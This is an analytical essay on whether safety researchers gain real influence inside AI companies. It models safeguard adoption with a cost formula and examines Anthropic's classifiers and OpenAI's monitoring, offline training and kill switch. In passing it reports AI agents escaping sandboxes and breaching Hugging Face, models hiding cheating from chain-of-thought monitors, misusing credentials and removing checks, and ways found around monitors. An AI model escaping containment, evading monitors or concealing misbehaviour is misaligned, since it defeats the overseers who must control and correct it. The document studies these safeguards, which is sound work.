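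In 2016 Elmore favoured placing safety-minded people in OpenAI, when the company was small enough for them to shape its culture. She says this changed around the launch of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a method that worked. Her larger complaint is that people avoid criticising the developers because they have signed nondisclosure agreements, hope to work there later, or have friends who do. This silences many people who never join the companies, which she considers unacceptable. In November 2025 she publicly criticised Carlsmith for going to Anthropic, and she later said the episode had made Mordechai Rorvig, a journalist at *FOOM Magazine*, reconsider such moves.

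A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* noted that almost everyone probably believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Elmore and her critics can both be partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose a newcomer joins 1,000 colleagues who all disagree with them, and everyone talks until they agree on the average view. The newcomer moves 99.9% of the way towards the colleagues, and each colleague moves 0.1% of the way towards the newcomer. For the newcomer, this is close to the corruption Elmore describes. But the colleagues' small shifts add up to as much movement as the newcomer's large one, and small shifts may be most valuable at a company building dangerous technology. Real colleagues don't simply average their opinions, and a chief executive's view counts for much more than a recruit's.

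Elmore's critics also pointed out that insiders gain a platform. One thought that a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security influenced public discussion much more than it would have if an unaffiliated group had published it. The same commenter suspected that the pressure to keep quiet is stronger for people who want jobs in AI policy. A commenter on Rogero's essay complained that critics distrust a well-paid engineer's belief that ordinary machine learning research will solve alignment because the belief is convenient, but overlook how convenient the opposite belief is for someone with a pleasant nonprofit job.

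A person who joins could limit the damage by living well below the salary and saving the rest, keeping friends outside the company, and announcing in advance what would make them leave. The last is probably the most useful, because it lets other people notice if the person's standards slip.

Researchers could test whether working at a developer changes people's judgment by asking them about AI risk before they join and again a few years later, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who declined offers. Without the comparison group, it would be hard to tell a change of mind from optimists' greater willingness to join. Elmore's post has no such data, and she acknowledged in the comments that she had left out much of her evidence. Resignations and public criticism by former staff show that some people keep their judgment, but not how many lose it.

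Research on corporate AI ethics staff gives some indirect evidence. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people who were trying to introduce ethics practices at technology companies, some of whom still worked there. They found that companies tended to leave this work to individuals instead of building it into their normal procedures. Some participants worried that evaluation and promotion metrics would penalise ethics work. Even people who had agreed to take part hesitated to be recorded, quoted or otherwise identified. One participant, referred to as Dave, had started the AI ethics initiatives at his previous company and left after realising that there were "no protections in place for me".

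These findings support Elmore's claim about silence better than her claim about corruption. Dave and the others seem to have kept their beliefs but worried about the consequences of acting on them. Interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and they miss anyone too nervous to take part. The study also covered an earlier kind of team, concerned mainly with fairness and responsibility in ordinary products. Today's safety staff at a frontier developer may find it easier to object because they may have more money, written risk thresholds to appeal to, and skills that competitors want, but their employers also have much more at stake in each model.

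### Staying to sound the alarm

Some people accept most of these objections and still want to work inside, because they hope to warn the world if something goes badly wrong. Rogero sympathizes with this plan but doubts it would work. Companies know about the risk of leaks, so he expects them to limit the most important information to senior researchers and restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some people already at the companies say privately that they would speak out, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do.

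The whistleblower also has to choose the right moment, because there will probably be only one chance. The law may stop a company from firing a known whistleblower, but managers can still move that person away from sensitive work. An employee therefore has a reason to save the warning for something serious, perhaps until it is too late. Rogero doesn't expect a single obvious turning point. He thinks there is already plenty of evidence that the companies are taking inordinate risks, and since that evidence hasn't been enough, an insider can't be sure what politicians or the public would accept as proof.

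In the comments on Remmelt's post, Shiller defended staying, arguing that employees who can't prevent a disaster can still create a paper trail of their concerns, which might be valuable later. They can add to this record for years without using up their one chance at a dramatic disclosure. A commenter on LessWrong thought that safety-minded people might do better in capability jobs, where they would see more of what the company was building. The commenter also said that colleagues find it easier to dismiss a worried safety specialist than a worried engineer.

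Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux. Remmelt was prepared to believe that safety researchers at these companies might do more good than harm if employees would expose bad practice, but in February 2024 didn't know of any who had. The LessWrong commenter replied that there was nothing to expose, because everyone knew the companies were trying to build very powerful AI and the existing models couldn't threaten humanity. Remmelt answered that insiders could already report copyrighted or illegal material in training data, or untested uses in hospitals and schools, and that waiting for clear signs of a catastrophe would leave no margin for error.

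Since the Hugging Face break-in, it has been harder to say that there is nothing to expose. But the break-in also points to a problem Rogero doesn't mention, which is that staff can only warn about dangers they have noticed. If a company isn't monitoring a model, its staff may not know that anything is wrong.

A case in which employees knew of a serious danger and kept quiet, or spoke up without effect, would strongly support Rogero's argument, while one in which an insider's warning stopped something dangerous in time would count against it. Public evidence of either kind is bound to be incomplete, because a company has little reason to announce that it fixed a problem after an internal complaint, and even less to announce that it ignored one. Resignations and dismissals are the main exception, since the person leaving sometimes explains why.

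### Which company and which job

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, takes a position between these camps. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote its article on the subject, told Remmelt that a job at a developer, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. In the passage Remmelt quoted, Hilton wrote that the question is complicated and that the answer will vary "from person to person, and role to role".

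Remmelt objected that people who find a vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board may never read the article, and guessed that more than half of the board's users knew little about the possible problems. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that staff had restored links to the article that had accidentally disappeared from the company descriptions. The organisation also dropped a listing for a prompt engineer and librarian. The advice may be sensible, but it can easily reach applicants without its conditions.

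The objections don't apply equally to every job. The objection about capabilities applies much more to someone who makes a chatbot's answers more pleasing than to someone who checks records of what internal agents have done. A celebrated philosopher lends a company more credibility than an unknown engineer. A junior employee on a product team may hear too little to warn anyone, though a senior employee has more to lose by speaking up.

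People who agree that the choice of company matters disagree about which one to choose. One commenter on Rogero's essay considered alignment work at OpenAI a lost cause but thought Anthropic was at least trying. Rogero agreed that Anthropic was trying but said it wasn't succeeding, and that it couldn't keep following its alignment researchers' advice for long if they opposed training the next model. Shlegeris's reasoning instead favours companies with fewer safety researchers, because one more adds least where there are already many. At any company, it is worth asking before accepting a job whether managers can move safety staff onto product work, and whether the contract would stop employees from criticising the company after they leave.

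## The view that insiders win only cheap safeguards

Rogero predicts that Anthropic will stop following its alignment researchers once they oppose training the next model. This is one instance of a more general view that insiders get roughly the safeguards the company was already close to adopting, and lose when a safeguard would take substantial money or time, or reduce capability. People who hold this view accept that safety staff get some methods adopted, and they needn't think the staff do harm. Shlegeris assumed something similar about the least careful developers when he imagined ten people on the inside with hardly any budget.

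The usual argument for this view is about competition. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike, who had worked on RLHF, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain large alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. He thought even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because developers who build on one company's model can easily switch to another's. OpenAI had released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and both rivals were used more widely. Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways, such as Stable Diffusion being free to download.

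### A condition for adoption

"Nearly have done anyway" is too vague to test. The condition below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer adopts a safeguard when

**B + P + I ≥ C**

- **B** is the developer's own benefit: a better product, fewer accidents, and anything its executives value for its own sake.
- **P** is outside pressure: what the developer would lose with customers, investors, regulators or the press by refusing.
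- **I** is insiders' influence: the extra cost the developer will accept because its safety staff argue for the safeguard.
- **C** is the safeguard's cost.

B, P, I and C must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Insiders change the outcome only when B + P is less than C and B + P + I is at least C. If B is 2, P is 1 and I is 2, the developer will accept a cost of up to 3 without its safety staff and up to 5 with them.

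| Cost of the safeguard | Without insiders | With insiders | Difference insiders make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts | Adopts | None |
| 4 | Refuses | Adopts | Decisive |
| 9 | Refuses | Refuses | None |

Here, insiders matter for safeguards that cost more than 3 and at most 5. Everybody can agree that some safeguards cost too much for any staff to win, so the dispute is about the size of I. A strict believer in the third position thinks it is close to zero. A more moderate one thinks it is real but much smaller than the cost of the safeguards that would matter most if a model became dangerous.

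Insiders can still win the safeguard that costs 9 if they cut its cost to 4 through better engineering, or if an incident raises outside pressure from 1 to 6. After such an incident, the developer would accept a cost of up to 8 without its safety staff's support and up to 10 with it, so that support would again decide the outcome. If pressure rose only to 4, the developer would still refuse, and if it rose to 7, the developer would adopt the safeguard whatever its staff thought.

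Pressure also fades. If P falls back to 1, the developer will again accept a cost of only 5, and it may drop a safeguard that still costs 9. Insiders who win an expensive safeguard after an incident therefore have limited time to make it cheaper.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting models' internal workings, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he would rather create this pressure without an incident. He likes safety frameworks because they produce "managed crises". When a test result crosses a threshold, people have a reason to build the protection they promised. This happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattack skills. Staff who prepare beforehand can also produce a better fix than people hurrying to unblock a launch. But the company writes the thresholds, and Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company that wants to get out of a published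 commitment will find a way. A framework therefore creates less pressure than a public failure or a law.

### Lowering the cost

Nanda's account of how companies choose safeguards suggests that insiders do much of their work on making them less burdensome to adopt. He said that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about whether a method solves a problem they care about, whether it damages performance elsewhere, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to implement. Academic papers often neglect the damage to performance elsewhere. A monitor meant to catch cybercrime is no use to a company if it also flags many ordinary requests, and Nanda said researchers often don't check for this.

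A safeguard can be hard to implement even when it needs almost no extra computation. Nanda imagined finding the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and turning it up. This would add a tiny amount of arithmetic, but someone would have to change highly optimised code that many teams share, and each team would have to consider whether the change broke anything of theirs. A separate program that reads the model's finished text meets less resistance. Shah said that a check that delays every response is probably a non-starter, and that a method several teams must build together is harder to introduce than a monitor that alerts one team. He considers datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors relatively easy to adopt.

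Insiders can reduce these burdens because they know what other teams will object to. Nanda said decision-makers find it much easier to accept code the safety team has already written than to give up their own engineers' time. He also recommends starting with something colleagues already want. For example, capability teams want to stop reward hacking, and a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, can catch it. Once the monitor is running, adding a check for more dangerous behaviour takes little extra work.

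Another way to cut costs is to use an expensive check only on the actions most likely to be dangerous. If a check uses ten times as much computing as the action it examines, running it on every action adds 1,000% to the bill, but running it on one action in a hundred adds 10%. This works only if someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance, because any that a cheap filter misses would skip the expensive check. Nanda said in another interview with 80,000 Hours that monitoring must be cheap because doubling the cost of running Gemini doubles the budget Google needs for it. He suggested probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity.

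### Would the company have done it anyway?

Nanda has the best challenge to the table's first row, where the developer adopts the cheap safeguard without help. He used to assume that someone was probably already working on any safety measure that would make money, and that nobody would allow one that wouldn't. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because companies "are not efficient markets internally". In finance, many people are paid to find and exploit missed opportunities, but few companies employ anyone to look for them across the whole organisation. Machine learning engineers also tend to fix the problems they can see today, which is usually sensible but leaves little time to prepare for subtler ones. Nanda says many things that nobody would mind, and some that people would welcome, will take very long or never happen unless a safety team does them.

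If he is right, B + P ≥ C means only that the developer would agree to the safeguard if someone proposed and built it. Insiders could then be responsible for many cheap safeguards that look inevitable afterwards. They could also affect which solution the company chooses. Nanda said the standard response to a safety problem is to add more fine-tuning data, which often works, but he doesn't expect it to work for deception. So without its safety staff, a company might still have tackled a problem, but badly.

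Nanda leads a safety team, so he has an interest in believing this, and he didn't name any safeguards that lapsed because no one pushed for them. But he was describing how his earlier view turned out to be wrong, and the mechanism is common in large organisations. The third position probably underrates what insiders do for cheap safeguards, even if it is right about expensive ones.

Other evidence from Google DeepMind supports the third position. Shah said the company used to survey its researchers about AI risk, including what had changed their minds about safety. With one exception, as he remembered it, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. Safety staff may have made the argument first, but the answers suggest that new models changed more minds than colleagues did. Shah also said that Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore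 its restrictions) while its models were too weak for misuse to be much of a concern. It is now trying to, and would use good outside research on the subject. In both cases the company came to value safety more as the technology changed.

### What each position predicts

If supporters of working inside AI companies are right, insiders have a lot of influence or greatly reduce costs. Developers would then sometimes adopt expensive safeguards during periods without outside pressure. Companies with strong safety teams would adopt them sooner than rivals under the same pressure, and safeguards would start to lapse when a company broke up the team that maintained them. Shah, one of these supporters, told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest force for making AI systems safer on a technical level.

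Critics of working inside AI companies make different predictions. Rogero would expect adoption to follow B, with methods that improve the product spreading quickly and the others going unused outside research papers. If Remmelt is right, a safety team lowers P by reassuring people outside. Suppose that outside pressure in the example would be 4 if the company had no safety team. The company would then accept a cost of up to 6, compared with 5 when it has the team, so a safeguard costing 6 would be adopted only if the team didn't exist. Elmore thinks employees gradually absorb their employer's views, so she should expect I to shrink and long-serving staff to ask for less.

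If the third position is right, we would expect nearly all the safeguards that staff win in quiet periods to be cheap. We would expect companies to adopt expensive ones after an incident, a new law or a similar move by a rival, and to weaken them when the pressure eases.

These predictions overlap. An expensive safeguard adopted a week after an incident fits the third position, but it also fits the supporters' view if safety staff had spent a year building it. Expensive safeguards adopted when there has been no recent incident separate the two views much better, as do comparisons between companies that faced the same incident with different preparation.

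### Measuring cost before the outcome

The view that insiders win only cheap safeguards can't be disproved if researchers judge a safeguard's cost by whether a company adopted it. To avoid this, they would have to estimate the cost before they knew the decision, using the proposal and the company's plans at the time. Leike's three taxes are a good place to start.

A performance tax can be expressed as the extra computing, as a percentage, that a safer model needs to match a less safe one. If the safer model has to produce two answers and pick the better one, its tax is 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, though it is 30% if the first attempt would have happened anyway. The time-to-deployment tax is the number of days added before release. Development taxes include staff, computing and payments to the people who rate the model's answers.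 Lost revenue can be added if a safeguard makes the company withhold a product or feature.

Whether a safeguard looks cheap depends on what is measured and when. Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, but Leike guessed that the whole project cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process also took about nine months for GPT-3, though by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a good model in three. A researcher who measured the effort only after the safeguard had become routine would underestimate how much it first took.

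Two safeguards with equal computing bills may also face very different resistance, depending on whether they apply to a product or to internal research. A 10% increase in the cost of a product can lose customers to a rival, while the same increase on internal research doesn't show up in any price. Leike expected companies to tolerate much larger performance taxes on AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise that share only to 11%.

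After estimating the cost, researchers would ask who proposed the safeguard, when they proposed it, and what happened in the weeks before the company agreed. If safety staff proposed it a year before an incident and executives accepted it a few days afterwards, the proposal and the incident probably both contributed. A company that installs a complicated monitor within days must already have had most of it. A rival's response to the same news gives some idea of what the company would have done without its own safety staff.

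Counting how often executives accept staff proposals would be misleading, because people avoid making requests they expect to be refused. Shah described his team's role as advisory. It can ask for more time before a launch, but only up to a point. Nanda advises safety staff to build a reputation as trusted technical advisers who call out scaremongering. Staff who follow this advice may win most of their requests because they have already dropped the ones that would burden the company most, so researchers would also need to know which proposals staff never submitted.

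High cost doesn't show that a safeguard works, either. Shah objected to judging companies by what they spend, since a company could hire contractors, ignore their results and still report 1,000 hours of testing. If a company pays for something useless because it looks responsible, that is evidence of outside pressure, but we learn little from it about insiders.

### What the public record leaves out

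Companies announce the safeguards they adopt but rarely the ones they turn down. The announcements usually credit the company, so it is hard to tell whether a researcher, a lawyer or a large customer first asked for a safeguard. Safety reports don't fill this gap. Shah said Google DeepMind's frontier safety report is mainly meant to state that the company has formally judged a model safe, and much less to give outsiders enough detail to check that judgment.

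People who leave in frustration mostly describe the arguments they lost, which tend to be about expensive safeguards because few people resign over a cheap one. Current staff have reasons to avoid making their employer look reckless. Some wins remain confidential, as do some defeats that no one thought worth resigning over.

These biases don't affect all safeguards equally. A company that gives up revenue or delays a model for safety will probably publicize it, since doing so makes the company look good. If the public record contains few costly safeguards adopted in quiet periods, that is some evidence that there were few. Companies have less reason to announce cheap safeguards, so their absence from the record is weak evidence that insiders achieved nothing. The public record therefore understates what insiders achieve on small matters. It may also exaggerate the split between cheap wins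 and expensive defeats, because the defeats that former employees describe are the expensive ones.

### What would refute it

The claim that influence fails exactly when a safeguard takes a lot of time or money has two parts. The first is that insiders fail to get such safeguards adopted. A good counterexample would be a safeguard that safety staff proposed and executives at first opposed, and that the company expected to take several weeks or a tenth of a product's running costs. The company would have to adopt it with no recent incident, legal requirement, customer demand or rival's example to explain the change, and keep it after the delay or expense became clear. One well-documented case would disprove the claim that this never happens, but it would take several, at more than one company, to show that insiders can do it regularly.

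The view also holds that insiders get cheap safeguards adopted. Documents showing that executives repeatedly refused measures that would have cost almost nothing would count against this. The obstacle in those cases would be something other than cost, such as secrecy, legal caution or leaders who don't believe in the risk, and making safeguards cheaper wouldn't help.

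## Costly safeguards that developers adopted

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the closest match on the public record to the counterexample described above, an expensive safeguard that a company adopted without being pushed by a public failure. These AI models run alongside Claude, check users' requests and Claude's responses, and cut off exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of OpenAI's expensive safeguards came later, in the months after its models broke into Hugging Face.

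### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's own safeguards researchers proposed the method, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They worried most about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on almost any forbidden question, because someone building a weapon needs many answers. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and block. A language model then generated example conversations from the list, and the team trained the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, staff can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

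Anthropic offered outsiders cash prizes to break an early version of a safeguard against jailbreaks. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the test questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. The refined version cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

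In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, this level covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make such weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was this capable, though it hadn't established this. It turned on the protections as a precaution, along with tighter security for the model's weights. It described the extra computing as moderate but gave no figure.

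Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, that for some models the classifiers come close to 5% of the total cost of inference, which cuts into Anthropic's margins. The earlier figure of 23.7% was measured against the model's own computing, so it equals about 19% of the total. If the two figures describe comparable models, the share had fallen by roughly three quarters in a year. In the same month, Anthropic's researchers published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It uses Claude's internal activity to screen every exchange with detectors that need little computing, and sends only the suspicious ones on to a classifier that needs more. The researchers put the extra computing at about 1%, with refusals on 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

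Anthropic's classifiers may be the counterexample described in the last section, a safeguard that would take at least a tenth of a product's running costs. Their cost was well above that threshold when Anthropic published the method and well below it a year later. When the company added them to Opus 4, the only public estimate was the high one, though staff may already have known how to lower the cost. Anthropic also kept them after the cost was clear, at least for the eight months up to Amodei's essay.

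The other conditions fit less well. There is no public sign that Anthropic's executives resisted the classifiers. The company had promised in its own policy to have protections ready before releasing a model at this level, so the classifiers let it sell Opus 4, and the arguing had probably happened when the company wrote the policy. Nanda's term "managed crisis" describes this well. OpenAI had also added a monitor for biological and chemical requests to its o3 model a month earlier. The insiders' influence, I in the earlier formula, is hard to isolate at a company whose leaders already agree with its safety staff.

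Amodei doubted that the arrangement was stable. He pointed out that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers, so each has a financial incentive to drop them. He thought legislation might eventually be needed.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

The trigger is much easier to identify at OpenAI, which extended its monitoring soon after the unmonitored test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The technique was at least 16 months old by then. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had shown that one language model could catch another cheating by reading its chain of thought, where models often stated their plans openly.

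The extension also disrupted research, on top of the 20% overhead described earlier. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one by one, starting with safety and alignment research. In mid-August a significant number were still waiting. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told The Register customers wouldn't pay for the monitoring directly, which leaves OpenAI to absorb the cost.

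By 29 October the system covered every RL run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra, along with all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI built it, like Anthropic's second set of classifiers, to use little compute on most activity and more on suspicious cases. But the most sensitive traffic, frontier RL runs and internal Codex sessions, skipped the lightweight detectors and went straight to an AI reviewer that examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If OpenAI comes to trust the detectors on that traffic, the overhead could fall a long way, as Anthropic's did. OpenAI runs the checks in the background so that training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish.

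OpenAI tested whether the new system would have helped in July by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as Business Today's *How OpenAI is monitoring its advanced AI models* also reported. OpenAI's staff had already studied the incident closely, and nobody has published an independent check of the test. OpenAI hasn't released detection rates either. The replay is decent evidence that the July monitoring gap mattered, but much weaker evidence of how well the monitors would work in the next incident, which will probably look different.

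An incident in September is more persuasive. A model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safeguards.

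In late October, only alerts from frontier training could page OpenAI staff at any hour, because there were too many false alarms to do this for all work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology site. Alerts from other work went out in office hours, and OpenAI had turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. The July break-in began in an evaluation, so under these rules a similar alert might have had to wait. Thirty hours' warning covers a weeknight, but an alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that outside evaluators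 had also found ways around an earlier version of the monitors.

OpenAI withdrew the internal model for long tasks, mentioned in the first section, after its own staff noticed failures. An employee who posts as roon called it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this hurt its internal work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the decision but objected that a company which keeps patching failures without fixing the underlying misalignment is "sitting on a time bomb". Spending a lot on monitoring would not fix that misalignment.

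### Training offline

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which it calls the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It restricts what each model can do inside its sandbox, separates the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, so a model would have to get through several barriers to get online.

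OpenAI hasn't said how much this costs, but some of the burdens are clear. Engineers have to supply web content and software inside the sealed environment so that models can learn to search the web and install software. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". The company also runs its strongest models continuously to attack the barriers. These models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and channels between tasks that should have been isolated.

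OpenAI began isolating its riskier workloads after July, but the September escape showed that the isolation was incomplete. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. It adopted the present rule only after this second incident. Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in October the company cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, having already done so for some, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The two rivals have different safety teams, yet they adopted much the same measure within weeks of each other, each after its own failures, which suggests that the failures were the main reason for the change.

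### Control Room and safety cases

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central switch for stopping research jobs. Each job gets its own identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing output for it. Once a person or a monitor cancels a job, the models stop answering it within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI hopes to remove the delay. Engineers put the switch in the shared software because researchers constantly change their own code, and a safeguard could easily be lost there.

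Control Room also denies every request if it fails, so a fault in the safety system can halt frontier research until someone fixes it. OpenAI accepted this drawback, but it hasn't published how often anyone has used the switch or how many of the stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In September, people had the alert within about 18 minutes, and the work ran for another two and a half hours. Control Room would have saved nearly all of that time if they spent it trying to shut down a complicated job, but very little if they spent most of it working out what had happened.

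OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research workload in which models act as agents. In September it had described safety cases for training as something to build towards, so at least part of that goal became a requirement within about six weeks. Two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic wrote the same year that some of the commitments in its own policy take the form of safety cases, and admitted that it wasn't obvious how to make the argument for a model with sophisticated strategic abilities.

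That difficulty remains, and it affects how much work OpenAI's requirement involves. An honest safety case for a capable agent might take weeks of testing, while a perfunctory one takes an afternoon. As Raj reported it, OpenAI's announcement did not specify who approves the safety cases or what they must contain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditing agents that use considerable computing power to look for misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that got in their way. OpenAI plans to make these audits a main source of evidence for its safety cases, which would make the cases more expensive and more convincing.

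### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI has a policy against scoring a model's chain of thought directly during reinforcement learning. The automated graders that set the reward are supposed to judge what the model did. The reasons come from the March 2025 research that also showed monitors could catch cheating. When researchers penalised models for thinking about cheating, the models often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so a monitor reading their reasoning could not detect it.

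This safeguard uses no extra computing, but OpenAI acknowledged that training the reasoning directly may improve performance in the short run. Unpoliced reasoning can also break the company's own content rules, so OpenAI may need a second model to summarise it for customers. Likewise, when a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves the reward unchanged, even though punishing it would be the obvious way to discourage the behaviour.

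OpenAI's safety and training researchers had reached this view well before the break-in, so the rule is a better example of staff influence than most of the measures of autumn 2026, though a less demanding one. Even this rule was imperfectly enforced. A new automated check found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of the training for several released models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT is chain of thought), Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found little sign that this had made the models harder to monitor.

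### Monitoring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic spent less on monitoring its own agents than on screening its customers. Its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by Diario TI, describes monitors that read the records of internal work afterwards and are weaker models than the ones they check. The company examined only a random 0.2% of some traffic. The incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic, and the company missed what fuller monitoring might have caught. Anthropic had paid for classifiers in 2025, so differences between companies' safety teams can't explain why it economised on internal monitoring the next year. A likelier reason is that the Responsible Scaling Policy made the classifiers a condition of selling Opus 4, while no comparable rule required complete internal monitoring.

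Google DeepMind is harder to assess. On 18 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, it published a plan for controlling its own AI agents that treats them as possible insider threats. The plan proposes to judge monitoring by how much activity it covers, how much it detects and how fast people respond. The company reported that a prototype had reviewed about a million completed tasks by coding agents, and that it used this work to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of the flagged cases were due to misunderstandings or overeagerness by the agents. John "Four" Flynn, a vice-president of security, told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in production, but the company hasn't said which part.

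No cost figures are available for any of these measures. Rohin Shah argued that almost every useful measure affects colleagues' work, and the one exception he made was reviewing records after the event. The prototype does exactly that, so it fits the view that insiders get safeguards adopted when they require little of the company. The live monitor may have required more. Google DeepMind publishes less about these decisions than OpenAI has since July, and there may be a comparable case that outsiders don't know about.

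### Falling costs, incidents and persuasion

The order of events gives the best clue to why the companies adopted these measures.

| Safeguard | In some use or proposed before | What came just before adoption | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers (Anthropic) | Staff paper, January 2025 | A model that might have reached the company's own threshold | 23.7% extra inference, later about 5% of the total |
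| Monitoring of all frontier RL runs and internal tool use (OpenAI) | Used on coding agents and some training runs | Hugging Face break-in | About 20% of the inference monitored |
| Offline training (OpenAI) | Partial isolation from July 2026 | September escape | No figure |
| Control Room (OpenAI) | Unknown | Both incidents | No figure |
| Safety cases for research agents (OpenAI) | Proposed for AI by 2024 | Both incidents | No figure |
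| No grading of reasoning (OpenAI) | Staff research, March 2025 | No public incident | Some short-run performance |

Falling costs only partly explain why developers adopted these safeguards. Anthropic committed to its classifiers before they became cheap, so the lower cost helps explain why it kept them but not why it started using them. OpenAI accepted monitoring at probably close to its full cost. Where the published cost was highest, a threshold or an incident influenced the decision more than any reduction in cost did.

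OpenAI announced the expanded monitoring on 18 August, about a month after it found out what its agents had done. It could move that fast because its staff had been developing monitors for more than a year. Without people who already knew how to build them, the company might have paused for longer and ended up with a worse system. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that the company now had requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek.

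The record doesn't show whether those people had asked for full coverage before July. If they had asked, and executives refused until a disaster persuaded them, then insiders failed to win an expensive safeguard on their own, as the third position predicts. If nobody had asked, the safety staff had underestimated the model along with everyone else, and the problem was one of foresight more than influence. Jakub Pachocki's explanation, that the company underestimated what the model could do, fits both cases. A dated internal proposal would settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

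It is also too early to know which safeguards will last. OpenAI widened its monitoring twice between August and November, and it concedes that its new requirements slow its releases. But the September escape renewed the pressure only two months after the first incident, so by early December the company hadn't yet had to keep these safeguards through a long period without incidents while a rival pulled ahead.

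## Safety review and model launches

A monitor or classifier makes a product more expensive, but the company can still sell it. Reviewers who object to a launch ask more of the company, which would have to delay the product, sell a restricted version or give it up. Launch decisions should therefore show how much influence insiders have, but companies document them poorly. The public almost never learns what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended, for example. Most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements, which tend to flatter the company, and from leaks, which often come from people who lost the internal argument.

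### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company said it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it was wary of showing the world what the newest models could do. It began offering Claude to the public that month, after the gap between its model and those already on the market had narrowed.

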